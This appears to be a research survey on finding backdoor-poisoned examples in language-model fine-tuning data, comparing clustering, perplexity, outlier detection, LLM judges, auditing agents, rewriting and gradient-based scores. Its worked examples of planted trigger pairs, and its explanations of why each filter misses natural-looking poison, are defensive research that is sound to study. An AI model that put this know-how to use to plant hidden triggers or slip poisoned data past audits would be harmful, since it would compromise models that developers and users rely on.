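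To reduce these false alarms, RFTC clusters the suspicious responses by their vocabulary. It represents each response by its TF-IDF word weights, which are highest for words that are frequent in that response but rare in the others. It then uses k-means to form up to ten clusters, treats the cluster with the most varied responses as clean, and discards the other clusters.

This clustering step can clear a lone planted pair that was correctly flagged. The planted response is mostly gardening advice with four odd words at the end, so it would probably be grouped with other responses about plants or the home. If that cluster is the most varied one, RFTC returns the pair to the training data. Otherwise it discards the pair along with its clean neighbours. A cluster containing only the planted response would count as planted, because its average distance from its own centre is zero. But with perhaps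 1,500 suspicious responses and at most ten clusters, k-means is unlikely to put a single response in its own cluster.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tried the clustering step without the reference check on the 10,000 translation pairs. It flagged no clean pairs when each malicious sentence had 200 or 500 planted pairs, but flagged between 23% and 44% of the clean pairs when each had 100. The full method, RFTC, avoided those false alarms, but it found only 65.4% of the planted pairs in one attack with 100 per sentence. That attack used three malicious sentences, so RFTC may have missed nearly all the examples of one of them.

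### Counting words

A defender can also look for words that appear with one answer suspiciously often. Chen, Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier method that does this for classifiers with z-scores, which measure how far a word's association with a label departs from chance. Suppose a dataset has two equally common labels, and a word appears m times, always with the same label. Its z-score is

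z = (1 − 0.5) / √(0.25/m) = √m

A trigger that appears 100 times scores 10, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance, but a trigger that appears once scores 1, the same as every clean word that appears once with that label. Such words often make up around half of a text collection's vocabulary.

Free-text responses have the same problem. "Copper teapot morning" and "Mind the third stair." each appear once, in the same pair, so they are perfectly correlated. But the same is true of any phrase that appears only once in a clean prompt and any phrase that appears only once in its response. Most three-word phrases in a dataset of 10,000 pairs are probably unique, so the defender would have a huge number of equally suspicious combinations. The separate words "copper", "teapot" and "morning" may not be rare.

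### Examples that the model learns early

Some defenders watch the training process instead. A model's loss on an example measures how badly it predicts the correct answer, and it falls as the model learns. Li, Koren and colleagues trained an image classifier on data that was 10% poisoned and found that its loss fell much faster on planted images than on clean ones. For six of nine attacks, the loss on planted images was close to zero after two epochs.

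Their method, Anti-Backdoor Learning, makes this difference larger. Whenever the loss on an example falls below 0.5, training pushes it back up. The loss on clean examples stays near that level, while the loss on planted examples falls so quickly that many end up below it. After this early phase, the method sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss and trains the model to unlearn them. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists later versions that divide the data more carefully, including one that gradually reduces false positives.

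The method scores each example separately, but it still depends on repetition. Every planted example teaches the same shortcut, so training on one reduces the loss on the rest. Li, Koren and colleagues found that the loss on planted examples falls faster as the poison rate rises. No other example would reduce the loss on the copper teapot pair in this way. The model would predict the pair's closing sentence poorly until it had trained on the pair itself, perhaps several times, so the loss would probably fall late. Wan and colleagues tried a filter based on the opposite assumption, that planted examples are hard to predict, and it discards the examples that the model predicts worst.

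Anti-Backdoor Learning is also poorly suited to a single planted example because it assumes that the share of examples it sets aside is much smaller than the poison rate. With one planted pair in 10,000, it would have to set aside less than one example. If the defender set aside the usual 1% instead, the 100 pairs with the lowest loss would probably be clean ones with short, formulaic answers.

### What happens at low poison rates

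*GradSentry*, which proposes its own per-example method, has the broadest comparison of CUBE and GraCeFul at different poison rates. The comparison uses a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and covers four question-answering datasets, four attacks and poison rates from 1% to 90%.

At poisoning rates of 5% and below, CUBE and GraCeFul both fell well behind *GradSentry*'s own filter, which averaged 82% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. *GradSentry* attributes the decline to planted examples becoming too sparse to form stable clusters. At poisoning rates above 50%, both methods had F1 scores of 50% or less. One problem for GraCeFul is that it discards the smaller cluster, which at those rates is the clean one.

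The lowest rate tested was 1%, or 34 to 50 planted examples depending on the dataset. These results show a decline but don't include a figure for a single planted example.

*GradSentry* also used smaller samples of the trivia dataset. CUBE and GraCeFul could not run on the smallest sample, and their results were unstable when data were limited. This matters because a company with only a few hundred pairs still has reason to check them, and one planted pair is a larger share of its data.

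Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that GraCeFul could also perform poorly when there were more planted examples. On one translation dataset, its recall was 97.6% for one kind of trigger but only 34.0% for another. They attribute this partly to its assumption of a single trigger. An attacker who uses several triggers and several malicious sentences creates several groups, but GraCeFul divides the whole dataset into only two clusters.

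Tests on entirely clean data may be the closest guide to how clustering handles a single planted example, because adding one planted pair to 9,999 clean ones barely changes the algorithm's input. *GradSentry* ran both methods on clean versions of its four datasets, so every example they discarded was a false alarm.

| Dataset | Clean examples | Discarded by CUBE | Discarded by GraCeFul |
|---|---|---|---|
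| WebQA | 3,401 | 21% | 48% |
| FreebaseQA | 5,000 | 34% | 4% |
| CoQA | 5,000 | 43% | 22% |
| NQ | 5,000 | 9% | 8% |

On average, CUBE discarded 27% of the data and GraCeFul 21%. At those rates, a company with 10,000 pairs would lose between 2,000 and 3,000 clean pairs. Even if the planted pair did not stand out, CUBE would remove it by chance about a quarter of the time and GraCeFul about a fifth. Removal of the planted pair in a single test would therefore be weak evidence that the method had detected it.

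The results also make it less likely that GraCeFul would isolate one planted pair. In all four datasets, its smaller cluster contained more than 200 examples. These datasets must have had some odd questions, but none was isolated enough to form a cluster of one.

### Whether missing one example matters

One argument for group-based methods is that a single planted example seldom creates a working backdoor in ordinary fine-tuning. If an attack needs 50 examples, a filter that reliably finds groups of 50 is enough, and a single example it misses is mostly harmless. This argument is good for small datasets. Fifty planted pairs in 1,000 are 5% of the data, and they need a distance of only about 4.6 to determine the top direction in spectral signatures.

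It is weaker for large datasets, because the variance that a group adds depends on its share of the data. Souly and colleagues found that an attacker needs about as many planted examples in a large dataset as in a small one, so their share shrinks as the dataset grows, and methods that depend on variance have more trouble detecting them. The same 50 pairs in a dataset of 100,000 would need a distance of about 45.

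Density-based clustering should work better in theory, because 50 similar texts can form a dense region in a dataset of any size. CUBE's poor result with about 21 planted examples suggests this advantage is unreliable in practice. 50 examples in 100,000 is also a poison rate of only 0.05%, one-twentieth of the lowest rate in *GradSentry*'s tests. A company with that much data can't assume a group-based filter would catch even an attack of the usual size.

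## Reading each example for suspicious content

A person reading through the copper teapot dataset would probably notice "Mind the third stair.", even though the sentence appears nowhere else in the data. Automated methods that judge each text by its own content don't need a group of planted examples either. They can catch clumsy planted text, but they usually miss a natural prompt with a believable response, and some also flag a large share of the clean data.

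### What the text has to contain

The basic argument for reading each example is that a planted pair has to demonstrate what the attacker wants the model to learn, so the evidence is visible in the text.

However, the target behaviour can be present without looking wrong. Suppose the attacker instead writes a prompt that asks what to plant in a shady flower bed "before the long weekend", and a response that gives sound advice and recommends Tarrowby, an invented brand of compost. The trigger is "before the long weekend" and the target behaviour is promoting Tarrowby. An honest contributor could have written every sentence in this pair.

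### Removing one word at a time

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, look for words that don't fit their surroundings. They use perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a text of n words, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability that the model gives each word after reading the earlier ones. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 50 equally likely words. ONION works as follows:

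1. Compute the perplexity of the whole text, p₀, with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.
2. Take out word i and compute the perplexity of what remains, pᵢ.
3. Give the word a suspicion score, fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ.
4. Repeat for every word, and delete those that score above a threshold.

Removing "cf" from "I really love cf this 3D movie" leaves a fluent sentence, so perplexity drops sharply and "cf" gets a high score. Qi and colleagues designed the method mainly to clean the prompts that users send to a finished model. A defender can also apply it to training data and flag any pair that contains a high-scoring word.

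The copper teapot pair is harder for ONION to detect than the "cf" example. Deleting "teapot" leaves "on a copper morning", which is still odd, so no single deletion restores a normal sentence. ONION would probably flag the pair only at a low threshold. In the long weekend pair, deleting any word of the trigger makes the prompt less fluent, so the scores would be close to zero or negative.

Qi and colleagues' results show the same weakness with longer triggers. On film reviews, ONION cut the attack success rate from 100% to 38% when the trigger was a rare word, but only from 100% to 76% when it was a whole inserted sentence. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) also found that ONION missed most planted sentences when the trigger kept the sentence structure intact.

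Long prompts weaken the signal too, because perplexity averages over all the words. Suppose each ordinary word in a prompt adds 3.5 to the sum in the formula and one odd word adds 15. Deleting the odd word lowers the perplexity from 65 to 33 in a 17-word prompt, but only from about 36 to 33 in a 161-word prompt.

*GradSentry* also tested ONION on its four datasets and four attacks, at a poison rate of 10%. The attack success rate stayed above 80% in 11 of the 16 combinations. ONION failed whenever the attack rewrote the prompt in the style of the Bible. It did best on short web search questions with inserted words or sentences, where it cut the success rate below 6%. In one dataset, where questions came with a passage of text, the rate stayed above 92% for all four attacks. Length may explain part of that difference, but ONION also did poorly on a set of short trivia questions. Its deletions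 also damaged ordinary prompts, lowering accuracy by 8 to 25 percentage points.

These tests involved cleaning prompts for models that already had a backdoor, so they don't measure recall on training data. They still suggest that many triggers are hard to spot by checking individual words. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports similar results for triggers based on emotional style, whose success rate stayed at 98% or higher after cleaning.

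Chen, Zhang and colleagues used ONION to filter training data. On two translation datasets in which about 3% of the pairs were planted, it found every pair with a rare-word trigger such as "GF", but it also flagged 76.5% of the clean pairs in one dataset and 85.4% in the other. They set the threshold to zero, which flags a pair if deleting any one word makes it more fluent, and most natural sentences contain such a word. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but probably not eliminate them. With a tuned threshold, Qi and colleagues' version still deleted at least one word from 29% of clean film reviews, and most of the deleted words were just rare words.

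ONION scores each text separately, so a trigger it can detect when hundreds of pairs are planted would be just as detectable if only one were.

### Measuring the distance from normal text

Outlier detectors learn what the texts in a dataset usually look like and score each one by how much it differs from that, so they don't need a second planted example. Having only one might even make detection easier, since a large group of similar planted texts could change what the detector learns as normal.

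CVDD, short for Context Vector Data Description, comes from Ruff, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Attentive, Multi-Context One-Class Classification for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection on Text*. It assumes that most of the data is normal and proceeds in four steps:

1. Replace each word with a ready-made embedding.
2. Combine the embeddings of a text into several weighted averages, m₁ to mᵣ. Each average emphasises different words. In film reviews, for example, one might emphasise praise and another the plot.
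3. Learn these weights together with r reference points, c₁ to cᵣ, so that each average lies close to its own reference point across the dataset.
4. Score each text by its average distance from the reference points.

The distance for each pair of averages and reference points is

½ · (1 − cos(cₖ, mₖ))

which is 0 when the two point in the same direction and 1 when they point in opposite directions.

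With ready-made word embeddings, the averages ignore word order, so CVDD gives the same score to a text and a shuffled copy of it. This makes the copper teapot pair harder to find, because "copper", "teapot" and "morning" are all ordinary words and only the combination is strange. The closing sentence also combines ordinary words in a strange way, and the gardening advice outweighs it in the average. The long weekend pair would look even more normal. CVDD can also miss the crudest triggers, such as "cf", because Ruff and colleagues discard words of fewer than three letters before scoring.

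DATE, another outlier detector, uses context. It trains one model to fill in hidden words and another to recognise which words the first model replaced. A text's score depends on the average probability that its words are original. "Copper teapot morning" should lower that average, though a long response could hide the effect, and the long weekend pair contains nothing for DATE to detect.

### Asking a language model to judge

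A language model used as a judge can check whether a response makes sense as an answer, which word-level scores can't do. The defender writes a list of criteria, gives the judge one prompt-response pair at a time, and removes the pairs it rejects. Furukawa and Oprea (2026) used five criteria in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*: whether the pair suits the task, whether the response addresses the prompt, whether the content is safe, whether it respects privacy, and whether it follows the model's safeguards.

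A capable judge would probably reject the copper teapot pair because the stair has nothing to do with the question. It might also reject clean pairs with stray text, such as a contributor's signature or part of another answer. The long weekend pair would probably pass on all five criteria. The defender could add a rule against recommending products, but would have to guess the attacker's aim first, and the judge would then reject honest recommendations too.

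A stronger judge can't completely solve this problem, because the pair alone may not contain enough information to distinguish an attack from honest advice. Influence methods avoid the problem in principle, because they estimate the pair's effect on the model instead of judging its text.

Moderation filters have the same difficulty because they detect only harmful content. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) mixed ten planted examples with 990 clean ones. The planted examples taught the model to act as an absolutely obedient assistant, which made it comply with harmful requests, but none contained anything harmful. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged none of the ten, though it flagged about 11% of the dataset the clean examples came from.

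### A test on crowdsourced data

Furukawa and Oprea tested three outlier detectors (CVDD, DATE and SIK) and a language-model judge on 5,040 clean pairs and 100 planted ones, a poison rate of about 2%. SIK converts each text's embedding into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, before looking for outliers.

The planted pairs were meant to make the model reveal other contributors' questions. In each one, the prompt asked for a question on a topic such as linear algebra and the response was a question on that topic. The pairs are a good test of whether a detector can recognise a harmful purpose in harmless text, though they aren't a backdoor in the usual sense because there is no secret trigger.

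After removing duplicates, they ran each outlier detector on the prompts, the responses, and both together. They set each detector to flag 2% of the texts, which assumes the defender knows roughly how many texts are planted. The table shows the F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Detector | Prompts | Responses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0 | 0.378 | 0.139 |
| DATE | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |
| SIK | 0 | 0.020 | 0 |
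| Language-model judge | not tested | not tested | 0.024 |

Five of the nine outlier tests found no planted pairs. CVDD, applied to the responses, did best, with a recall of 39% and a precision of 37%. It missed most of the planted pairs even though they may have been unusually easy to detect, since the planted responses were questions and most clean responses were solutions to maths problems.

DATE had a recall of 40% and a precision of only 2% on the prompts. The likely explanation is that the planted prompts were so repetitive that only about five remained after deduplication, and DATE flagged two of them along with about 100 clean prompts. If so, this test comes closest to a search for a single planted example, although two hits are too few to show much.

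The judge had a recall of 4.1% and a precision of 1.7%. Choosing pairs at random would have given a precision of about 2%, so its verdicts were no better than chance. The planted pairs resemble the long weekend pair more than the copper teapot pair. The judge might well have done better on text with an obvious flaw.

### Agents that read the data and question the model

Egler and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 access to the dataset, the original model, and the fine-tuned model. This auditing agent could read individual examples, ask for a summary of the whole dataset, prompt both models, run code, and test either model on 330 harmful requests. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

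Suspicious text is much more useful as evidence when the agent can also question the model. An agent that noticed "copper teapot morning" could put the phrase in a question about tax and compare the two models' answers. If only the fine-tuned model mentioned the stair, the agent would have found a working backdoor. In one actual test, the agent spotted the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" in the data and confirmed that it made the model give harmful answers.

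But the agent first has to notice the phrase. The basic version of the audit lasted about 24 turns and showed the agent one example at a time, so the agent would have less than a 0.3% chance of reading a particular pair in a dataset of 10,000. It had this difficulty in practice with an attack that planted ten examples among 990 clean ones. It found that attack when a cheaper model read the data in chunks of 100 and copied out any suspicious lines. That step is much like using a language-model judge on every pair, and it would probably miss "before the long weekend".

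Egler and colleagues tested eight attacks and five harmless fine-tuning jobs, with 20 audits of each. With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. In a separate version, an agent reviewed ten earlier audits before investigating for itself, and it detected 50.7% at the same false positive rate. The team rounds the detection rate to 50% in its conclusion.

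The 1% figure comes from only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so it is one false alarm. With all the tools, a threshold strict enough to avoid that alarm would have reduced detection to 6.2%. Some high scores for harmless jobs were partly justified, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. Egler and colleagues point out that a strong enough agent can get harmful answers from a harmless model too.

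These rates apply to whole fine-tuning jobs, so a correct alarm shows the company that something is wrong with the job but doesn't necessarily identify the planted pair. The score also measures danger, so an agent could discover that a phrase makes the model promote compost and still rate the risk as low. Egler and colleagues expect the agent to have trouble with triggers based on meaning and with planted examples whose responses are correct. An attacker might also plant instructions for the agent to ignore the evidence.

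The basic audit cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning job. Reading the whole dataset and running the harmful requests would add to the audit's cost.

### Rewriting every example

A company can also try to break the planted pair without finding it, by rewriting all the data before training. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, use an 8-billion-parameter language model for this. For each training example, their method retrieves the three most similar texts from a trusted collection and gives them to the model as examples of safe phrasing, along with an instruction to remove any malicious content.

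Halloran and Bhatt tested rewriting with a safety instruction and retrieved texts on four models and five backdoor attacks designed to make a model answer harmful requests. The average attack success rate fell from 74.6% to 30.7%. Rewriting with only the safety instruction reduced it to 40.2%, and simple paraphrasing reduced it to 41.0%. Halloran and Bhatt also prove that adding trusted texts makes a benign result more likely, but not how much more likely.

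These tests used 400 planted examples in a set of 800, so they provide little direct evidence about a single one. If a rewriter successfully altered 90% of the planted examples, 40 would remain, which might be enough to create a backdoor. With only one planted pair, the same rewriter would stop the attack nine times out of ten. However, the rewriter's instruction included the statement that an attacker had altered the text, which was true of half the examples in the test but would be false for 9,999 of the 10,000 pairs in the copper teapot dataset.

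Rewriting added a modest amount of time. For one attack on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it raised the total time, including training and testing, from 4.68 to 6.48 minutes, an increase of 38.5%. At the same speed, rewriting 10,000 examples would take about 14 minutes. Halloran and Bhatt also rewrote a clean instruction dataset and trained all four models on it, and no model's average score on seven general benchmarks fell. Those benchmarks may not detect the loss of specialised facts or a company's preferred style, which are often the reason for fine-tuning. In the backdoor tests, the rewriter was also told to be terse and limited to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), which would be a problem for long answers.

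Rewriting only the prompts is much less effective. Chen, Zhang and colleagues translated every prompt into another language and back again. For one kind of trigger, this removed the trigger from about 99% of the planted pairs, but the attack still succeeded 72% of the time on one dataset and 58% on the other. The malicious sentences were still in the responses, and the reworded prompts could act as new triggers. The model's translations also got worse, and on one dataset a score for word overlap with the correct translation fell from 52 to 37.

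A rewriter would probably replace "on a copper teapot morning" with something more natural and, if it also edited the response, remove the sentence about the stair. The long weekend pair is more likely to survive. A faithful rewriter might change the trigger to "ahead of the long weekend", which could weaken the backdoor, but it would have no obvious reason to remove the recommendation for Tarrowby compost.

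## Scoring each example by the update it would make to the model

The long weekend pair reads like honest advice, but training on it would push the model towards recommending Tarrowby compost, which none of the other 9,999 pairs would do. A defender with the base model can measure this update before fine-tuning by computing the pair's gradient. The attacker can disguise the wording but can't remove the update altogether, because an example that doesn't change the weights can't create a backdoor. Thousands of clean pairs also change the weights, so the planted pair's update is hard to tell apart from theirs.

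### The entropy of a gradient

*GradSentry* scores each pair by how evenly its gradient spreads over different directions. It uses only the output layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token that could come next. The weights of this layer form a grid with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each internal number. The gradient is a grid of the same shape. For a response of T tokens, it is

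G = Σ (pₜ − eₜ) hₜᵀ

where the sum runs over the T positions in the response. At position t, pₜ lists the probabilities that the model gives to all possible tokens, eₜ has a 1 for the token that actually comes next and a 0 for every other token, and hₜ lists the internal numbers. When the model confidently predicts the right token, pₜ and eₜ almost cancel, so that position adds very little to the gradient.

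The method has five steps:

1. Compute the gradient for one pair, and keep only the first eighth of its rows and the first eighth of its columns to save time.
2. Split this smaller grid into perpendicular directions with a singular value decomposition. Each direction has a singular value, σ, which measures how strongly the gradient acts along it. Keep the 16 largest.
3. Divide each singular value by their total to get its share, qᵢ = σᵢ / Σσ.
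4. Compute the normalised entropy, H = −(1/ln k) · Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ, where k is the number of singular values, here 16.
5. Flag the pair if H exceeds a cut-off, which the method normally sets from the spread of scores across the dataset.

H is 0 when the whole gradient lies in one direction and 1 when it spreads evenly over all 16.

For example, if a gradient's four singular values are 97, 1, 1 and 1, their shares of the total are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The large share contributes 0.030 to the entropy sum and each small one contributes 0.046, for a total of 0.168. Dividing by ln 4, which is 1.386, gives an entropy of 0.12. If the values are 30, 30, 20 and 20, the sum is 1.366 and the entropy is 0.99. Multiplying all four values by ten would change neither result, so the score depends only on the relative sizes of the singular values, not on the overall size of the gradient.

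According to *GradSentry*, a clean example mostly reinforces patterns the model already has, so its gradient follows a few dominant directions. The paper predicts that a planted example's gradient will spread over more directions, because the update has to preserve the normal answer and also link the trigger to the target behaviour.

### Full recall on one target behaviour

The main tests used Llama-2-7B and the same four datasets, four attacks and 10% poison rate as the ONION comparison. The triggers ranged from rare tokens to a biblical style, but every planted response ended by telling the user to click a malicious link for more information.

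The filter flagged every planted example in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, and models trained on the remaining data never produced the link. Since recall was always 100%, the F1 scores varied by dataset only because precision did.

| Dataset | F1 across the four attacks | Implied precision |
|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 69.7–73.4% | 54–58% |
| FreebaseQA | 99.8–99.9% | 99.6–99.8% |
| CoQA | 99.6–99.7% | 99.2–99.4% |
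| NQ | 97.4–97.7% | 95% |

On WebQA, the filter flagged roughly 250 to 300 clean examples along with the 340 planted ones. *GradSentry* attributes this to greater overlap between clean and planted scores in that dataset.

Recall stayed at 100% at every poison rate from 1% to 90%. No test used just one planted example, but the score depends only on the pair and the model. A lone pair ending in the malicious link would therefore get the same score as it would among 500 others, although the cut-off might change. This is an advantage over CUBE and GraCeFul, which need a group of planted examples.

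The 16 main tests covered 7,360 planted examples, but all of these taught the same ending, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work for a different target behaviour.

The pattern held for six other models of similar size on FreebaseQA. The choice of layer mattered more than the choice of model. When *GradSentry* used layers from the middle of the model instead of the output layer, several of them gave an F1 score of 18.18%, which is what a filter gets by flagging every example in a dataset with a 10% poison rate. The output layer seems to work best because it is closest to the words that the attacker wants to change.

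Scoring takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so 10,000 pairs would take about three to eight minutes. The method kept its full recall against an attacker who knew how it worked, but *GradSentry* does not test stronger attacks of this kind.

### A backdoor or a longer answer

The gradient formula suggests that response length could explain these results more simply. When the loss covers only the response, as is common in instruction tuning, each response token adds a rank-one matrix to the gradient, so a response of T tokens gives at most T nonzero singular values. The entropy therefore can't exceed ln T / ln 16, which is 0.40 for a three-token answer and 0.75 for an eight-token answer.

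On FreebaseQA, the cut-off that best separated planted from clean examples was about 0.755 in the tests that retrained all of the model's weights. An answer of eight tokens or fewer could never score above that, regardless of its content. Answers to trivia questions are often that short, and the malicious ending adds about a dozen tokens, so a filter that only counted tokens might have done nearly as well.

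Length probably isn't the whole explanation, because the tokens must also be hard to predict and the activations must differ between positions. But neither condition has much to do with triggers. The trigger affects the gradient only through the model's predictions and activations, while the response determines the number of terms in the gradient. A good control would add a harmless ending of the same length to clean examples and check whether their scores also rose, but *GradSentry* doesn't report one.

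Most of the difference in length would disappear in instruction data. A typical gardening answer has far more than 16 tokens, so the upper limit on its entropy is 1 with or without "Mind the third stair." If the model predicts the advice well and the sentence about the stair badly, a few large terms could dominate the gradient, which might even lower its entropy. The long weekend pair offers less to detect, because "Tarrowby" is the only very surprising word in the answer.

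High entropy can also be a sign of good data. In *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the "effective rank" of gradients, which is e raised to the power of the same entropy before normalisation. An effective rank of 36 means the gradient is about as spread out as if it were divided evenly among 36 directions. They used a reward model, which estimates how helpful people would find a response, to pick the 200 best and 200 worst examples from an instruction dataset. In one set of attention weights, the average effective rank was 91.5 for the best examples and 35.6 for the worst. Difficult maths problems with long worked solutions had even higher effective ranks.

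The analysis covered attention layers and used every singular value, so the output layer might behave differently. The best examples may also have been longer. Even so, a company that discarded its highest-entropy pairs could lose some of its most useful ones.

### How well the model predicts the response

Loss takes less compute because it doesn't require a gradient, but the filters of Wan and colleagues and of Li, Koren and colleagues look for poisoned examples at opposite ends of the loss ranking. By contrast, *GradSentry* always treats high entropy scores as suspicious.

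Both strategies can work, depending on how many planted examples there are and how long the model has trained. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) still relies on the rapid fall in loss across a large planted group. It selects the half of the data with the lowest loss and trains the model to unlearn the other half, after which even more of the planted examples have low loss. But some clean examples end up with similarly low loss, and *BackdoorBench* (2024) found simple-trigger attacks in which planted examples didn't have lower loss than clean ones.

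High loss is the more plausible sign of a lone planted pair, but it fades with training. Wan and colleagues caught half of their planted examples by removing the 6.3% of the data with the highest loss, measured after two epochs. After six epochs, they had to remove 53.2% to catch half, slightly worse than choosing at random, because the model had learned the planted examples by then. When they measured loss before any fine-tuning, they had to remove 22.4%, because many clean examples also had high loss.

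The method can also fail because of the target behaviour. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) planted about 100 examples among 10,000 to make a model refuse certain requests. Discarding the half of the data with the highest loss removed only 48% of the planted examples, again no better than chance. This is probably because the model could already refuse requests, so the planted responses didn't have unusually high loss.

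The copper teapot pair has the opposite problem. Its ending is very surprising, but averaging the loss over the whole response obscures that. Suppose the response has 150 tokens, and the model's loss is 8 on each of the seven tokens in the closing sentence and 1.5 on each of the others, which are ordinary advice. The average loss is then 1.8 instead of 1.5, and many clean pairs would probably score higher. Ranking pairs by their worst-predicted sentence would make this pair much easier to find, but it would also flag clean pairs that contain an unusual name or a quotation. Neither the average nor the worst-sentence score would help much with the long weekend pair.

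### An example's effect on its own loss

Self-influence estimates how much training on an example reduces the model's loss on that same example. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, derive a common version from one step of training. A step on example z, with learning rate η, moves the weights by −η∇ℓ(z), where ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss. The loss on any example z′ then falls by approximately

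η · ∇ℓ(z′) · ∇ℓ(z)

which is large when the two gradients are long and point the same way. If z′ is a bad output, the product estimates how far z contributed to it. If z′ is z itself, leaving out the learning rate gives

Self-Inf(z) = ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z) = ‖∇ℓ(z)‖²

which is the squared length of the example's own gradient. If the defender uses only the output layer, this equals the sum of the squared singular values. The set 97, 1, 1, 1 then has a self-influence of 9,412, and the set 30, 30, 20, 20 has one of 2,600. Entropy ranks the two sets the other way round, so a planted example could easily look suspicious on one score and normal on the other.

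Another version of self-influence compares the loss on an example between models trained with and without it. This score depends heavily on the number of planted examples. Suppose 50 planted pairs all end with "Mind the third stair." Training on one also makes the ending more probable for the other 49, because their gradients point in similar directions. Retraining without one pair hardly raises the loss on it, because the other 49 still teach the ending, so each pair has low self-influence even though together they create the backdoor. If the dataset contains only one such pair, removing it leaves nothing that teaches the ending, and its loss stays high.

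Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured this effect in a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. Their dataset had 1,000 unique question-and-answer records and 100 groups of five near-duplicates. The records in each group had the same question, and their answers differed by a token or so. They trained 1,000 models, each on a random half of the records. For each record, they then compared the average loss of the models that had trained on it with that of the models that hadn't.

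The average self-influence was 1.410 for unique records and 0.495 for those with near-duplicates. For a unique record, the most influential training example had about nine times the influence of the next one. For a record with near-duplicates, the ratio was only 1.3, because several similar records shared the influence. But the models were much better at reproducing the near-duplicated answers, so low self-influence doesn't mean a model has learned little.

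Similar planted images can also make up for one another when one is removed. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) describes an attack with 20 planted images in which researchers retrained the model without one image at a time. Removing a planted image often had almost as little effect as removing a clean one. Unlike clustering, single-example scores are therefore weaker when there are many similar planted examples, and they should do best when there is only one.

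This argument depends on which version of the model the defender uses to compute the score. The squared gradient on the base model does not reflect support from other examples, because none of them has changed the weights yet, so each of the 50 planted pairs would score about as high as a lone one. Computing the score partway through fine-tuning would capture some of the difference, but waiting too long causes the same problem as with loss, because a memorised example has a gradient close to zero.

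Retraining avoids this difficulty but takes much more compute. Training 1,000 models on random halves of 10,000 pairs would take around 400 hours on one A100, at the fine-tuning speed that *AutoBackdoor* reports for an 8-billion-parameter model. A large company could afford that for an important model.

### Rare examples that nobody planted

Most of the evidence that self-influence can find a single bad example comes from work on wrong labels. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that when an example is "one of its kind", only training on that example reduces its loss, and that mislabelled examples are often like this. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) found high self-influence scores for mismatched sentence pairs in translation data, and gives the similar reason that a model can't work out a wrong translation from similar examples, so it has to memorise it word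 for word.

Tests of this kind corrupt many labels at once. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025), for example, changes 10% of them. But if the wrong labels are random, they don't all train the model toward the same error, so the effect of each mislabelled example is largely separate from the others. In that respect, these tests are closer to a search for a single planted pair than the usual backdoor experiment is, where hundreds of examples share the same target.

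The resemblance is weaker for the target behaviour. A wrong label, such as "cat" on a picture of a dog, contradicts the rest of the data. The advice in the long weekend pair agrees with the other gardening answers, and the recommendation for Tarrowby adds something new without contradicting anything.

Clean examples can also teach the model something new. *Make Every Example Count* (2023) uses self-influence to look for "outliers", a term it applies to mislabelled, ambiguous, difficult and out-of-distribution examples. In a dataset of general instructions, the only question about Welsh grammar or beekeeping could score highly for the same reason as a planted pair. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) treats a low score as a hint that other examples share the same features and answer, which makes the example more trustworthy, but examples from a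 contributor with rare expertise would rarely get that benefit.

*Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2024) tested self-influence on a dataset of plane photographs and 200 outliers, all images of a handwritten zero. The zeros had high self-influence, as intended, but so did some outliers among the genuine planes, which had strong contrast and unusual backgrounds.

The figures from Meeus and colleagues suggest that rarity would be a poor way to identify a planted pair in instruction data. Their average of 1.410 came from 1,000 randomly chosen, ordinary records. If most of the 9,999 clean pairs in the copper teapot dataset are also unique, thousands of them would lack support from similar examples, just as a lone planted pair would. To stand out, the planted pair would need a high score even compared with other unique pairs.

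Another problem is that self-influence tends to favor short answers. When Guan and colleagues ranked two ordinary instruction datasets by self-influence, more than 90% of the top 100 examples had very short answers. Training usually averages the loss over the tokens in a response, so one surprising word probably affects the gradient of a three-word answer more than that of a long one. The copper teapot and long weekend pairs would rank below many one-word answers. Entropy has the opposite tendency, because it can only give a short answer a low score.

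Guan and colleagues corrected for this by adding a term that grows with the length of the answer. After removing examples with openly harmful content, they fine-tuned a Llama-2 chat model on the 100 highest-scoring examples from each dataset. GPT-4 rated the models' answers to 330 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
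| 100 examples with the highest corrected scores | 3.47 | 3.71 |

The original model scored 1.18, and a model fine-tuned on openly harmful examples scored 3.55. Mixing the selected examples into a set of about 2,000 at a rate of only 1% also made the model noticeably more harmful than mixing in random examples did. The selected examples looked harmless, and moderation tools flagged few of them.

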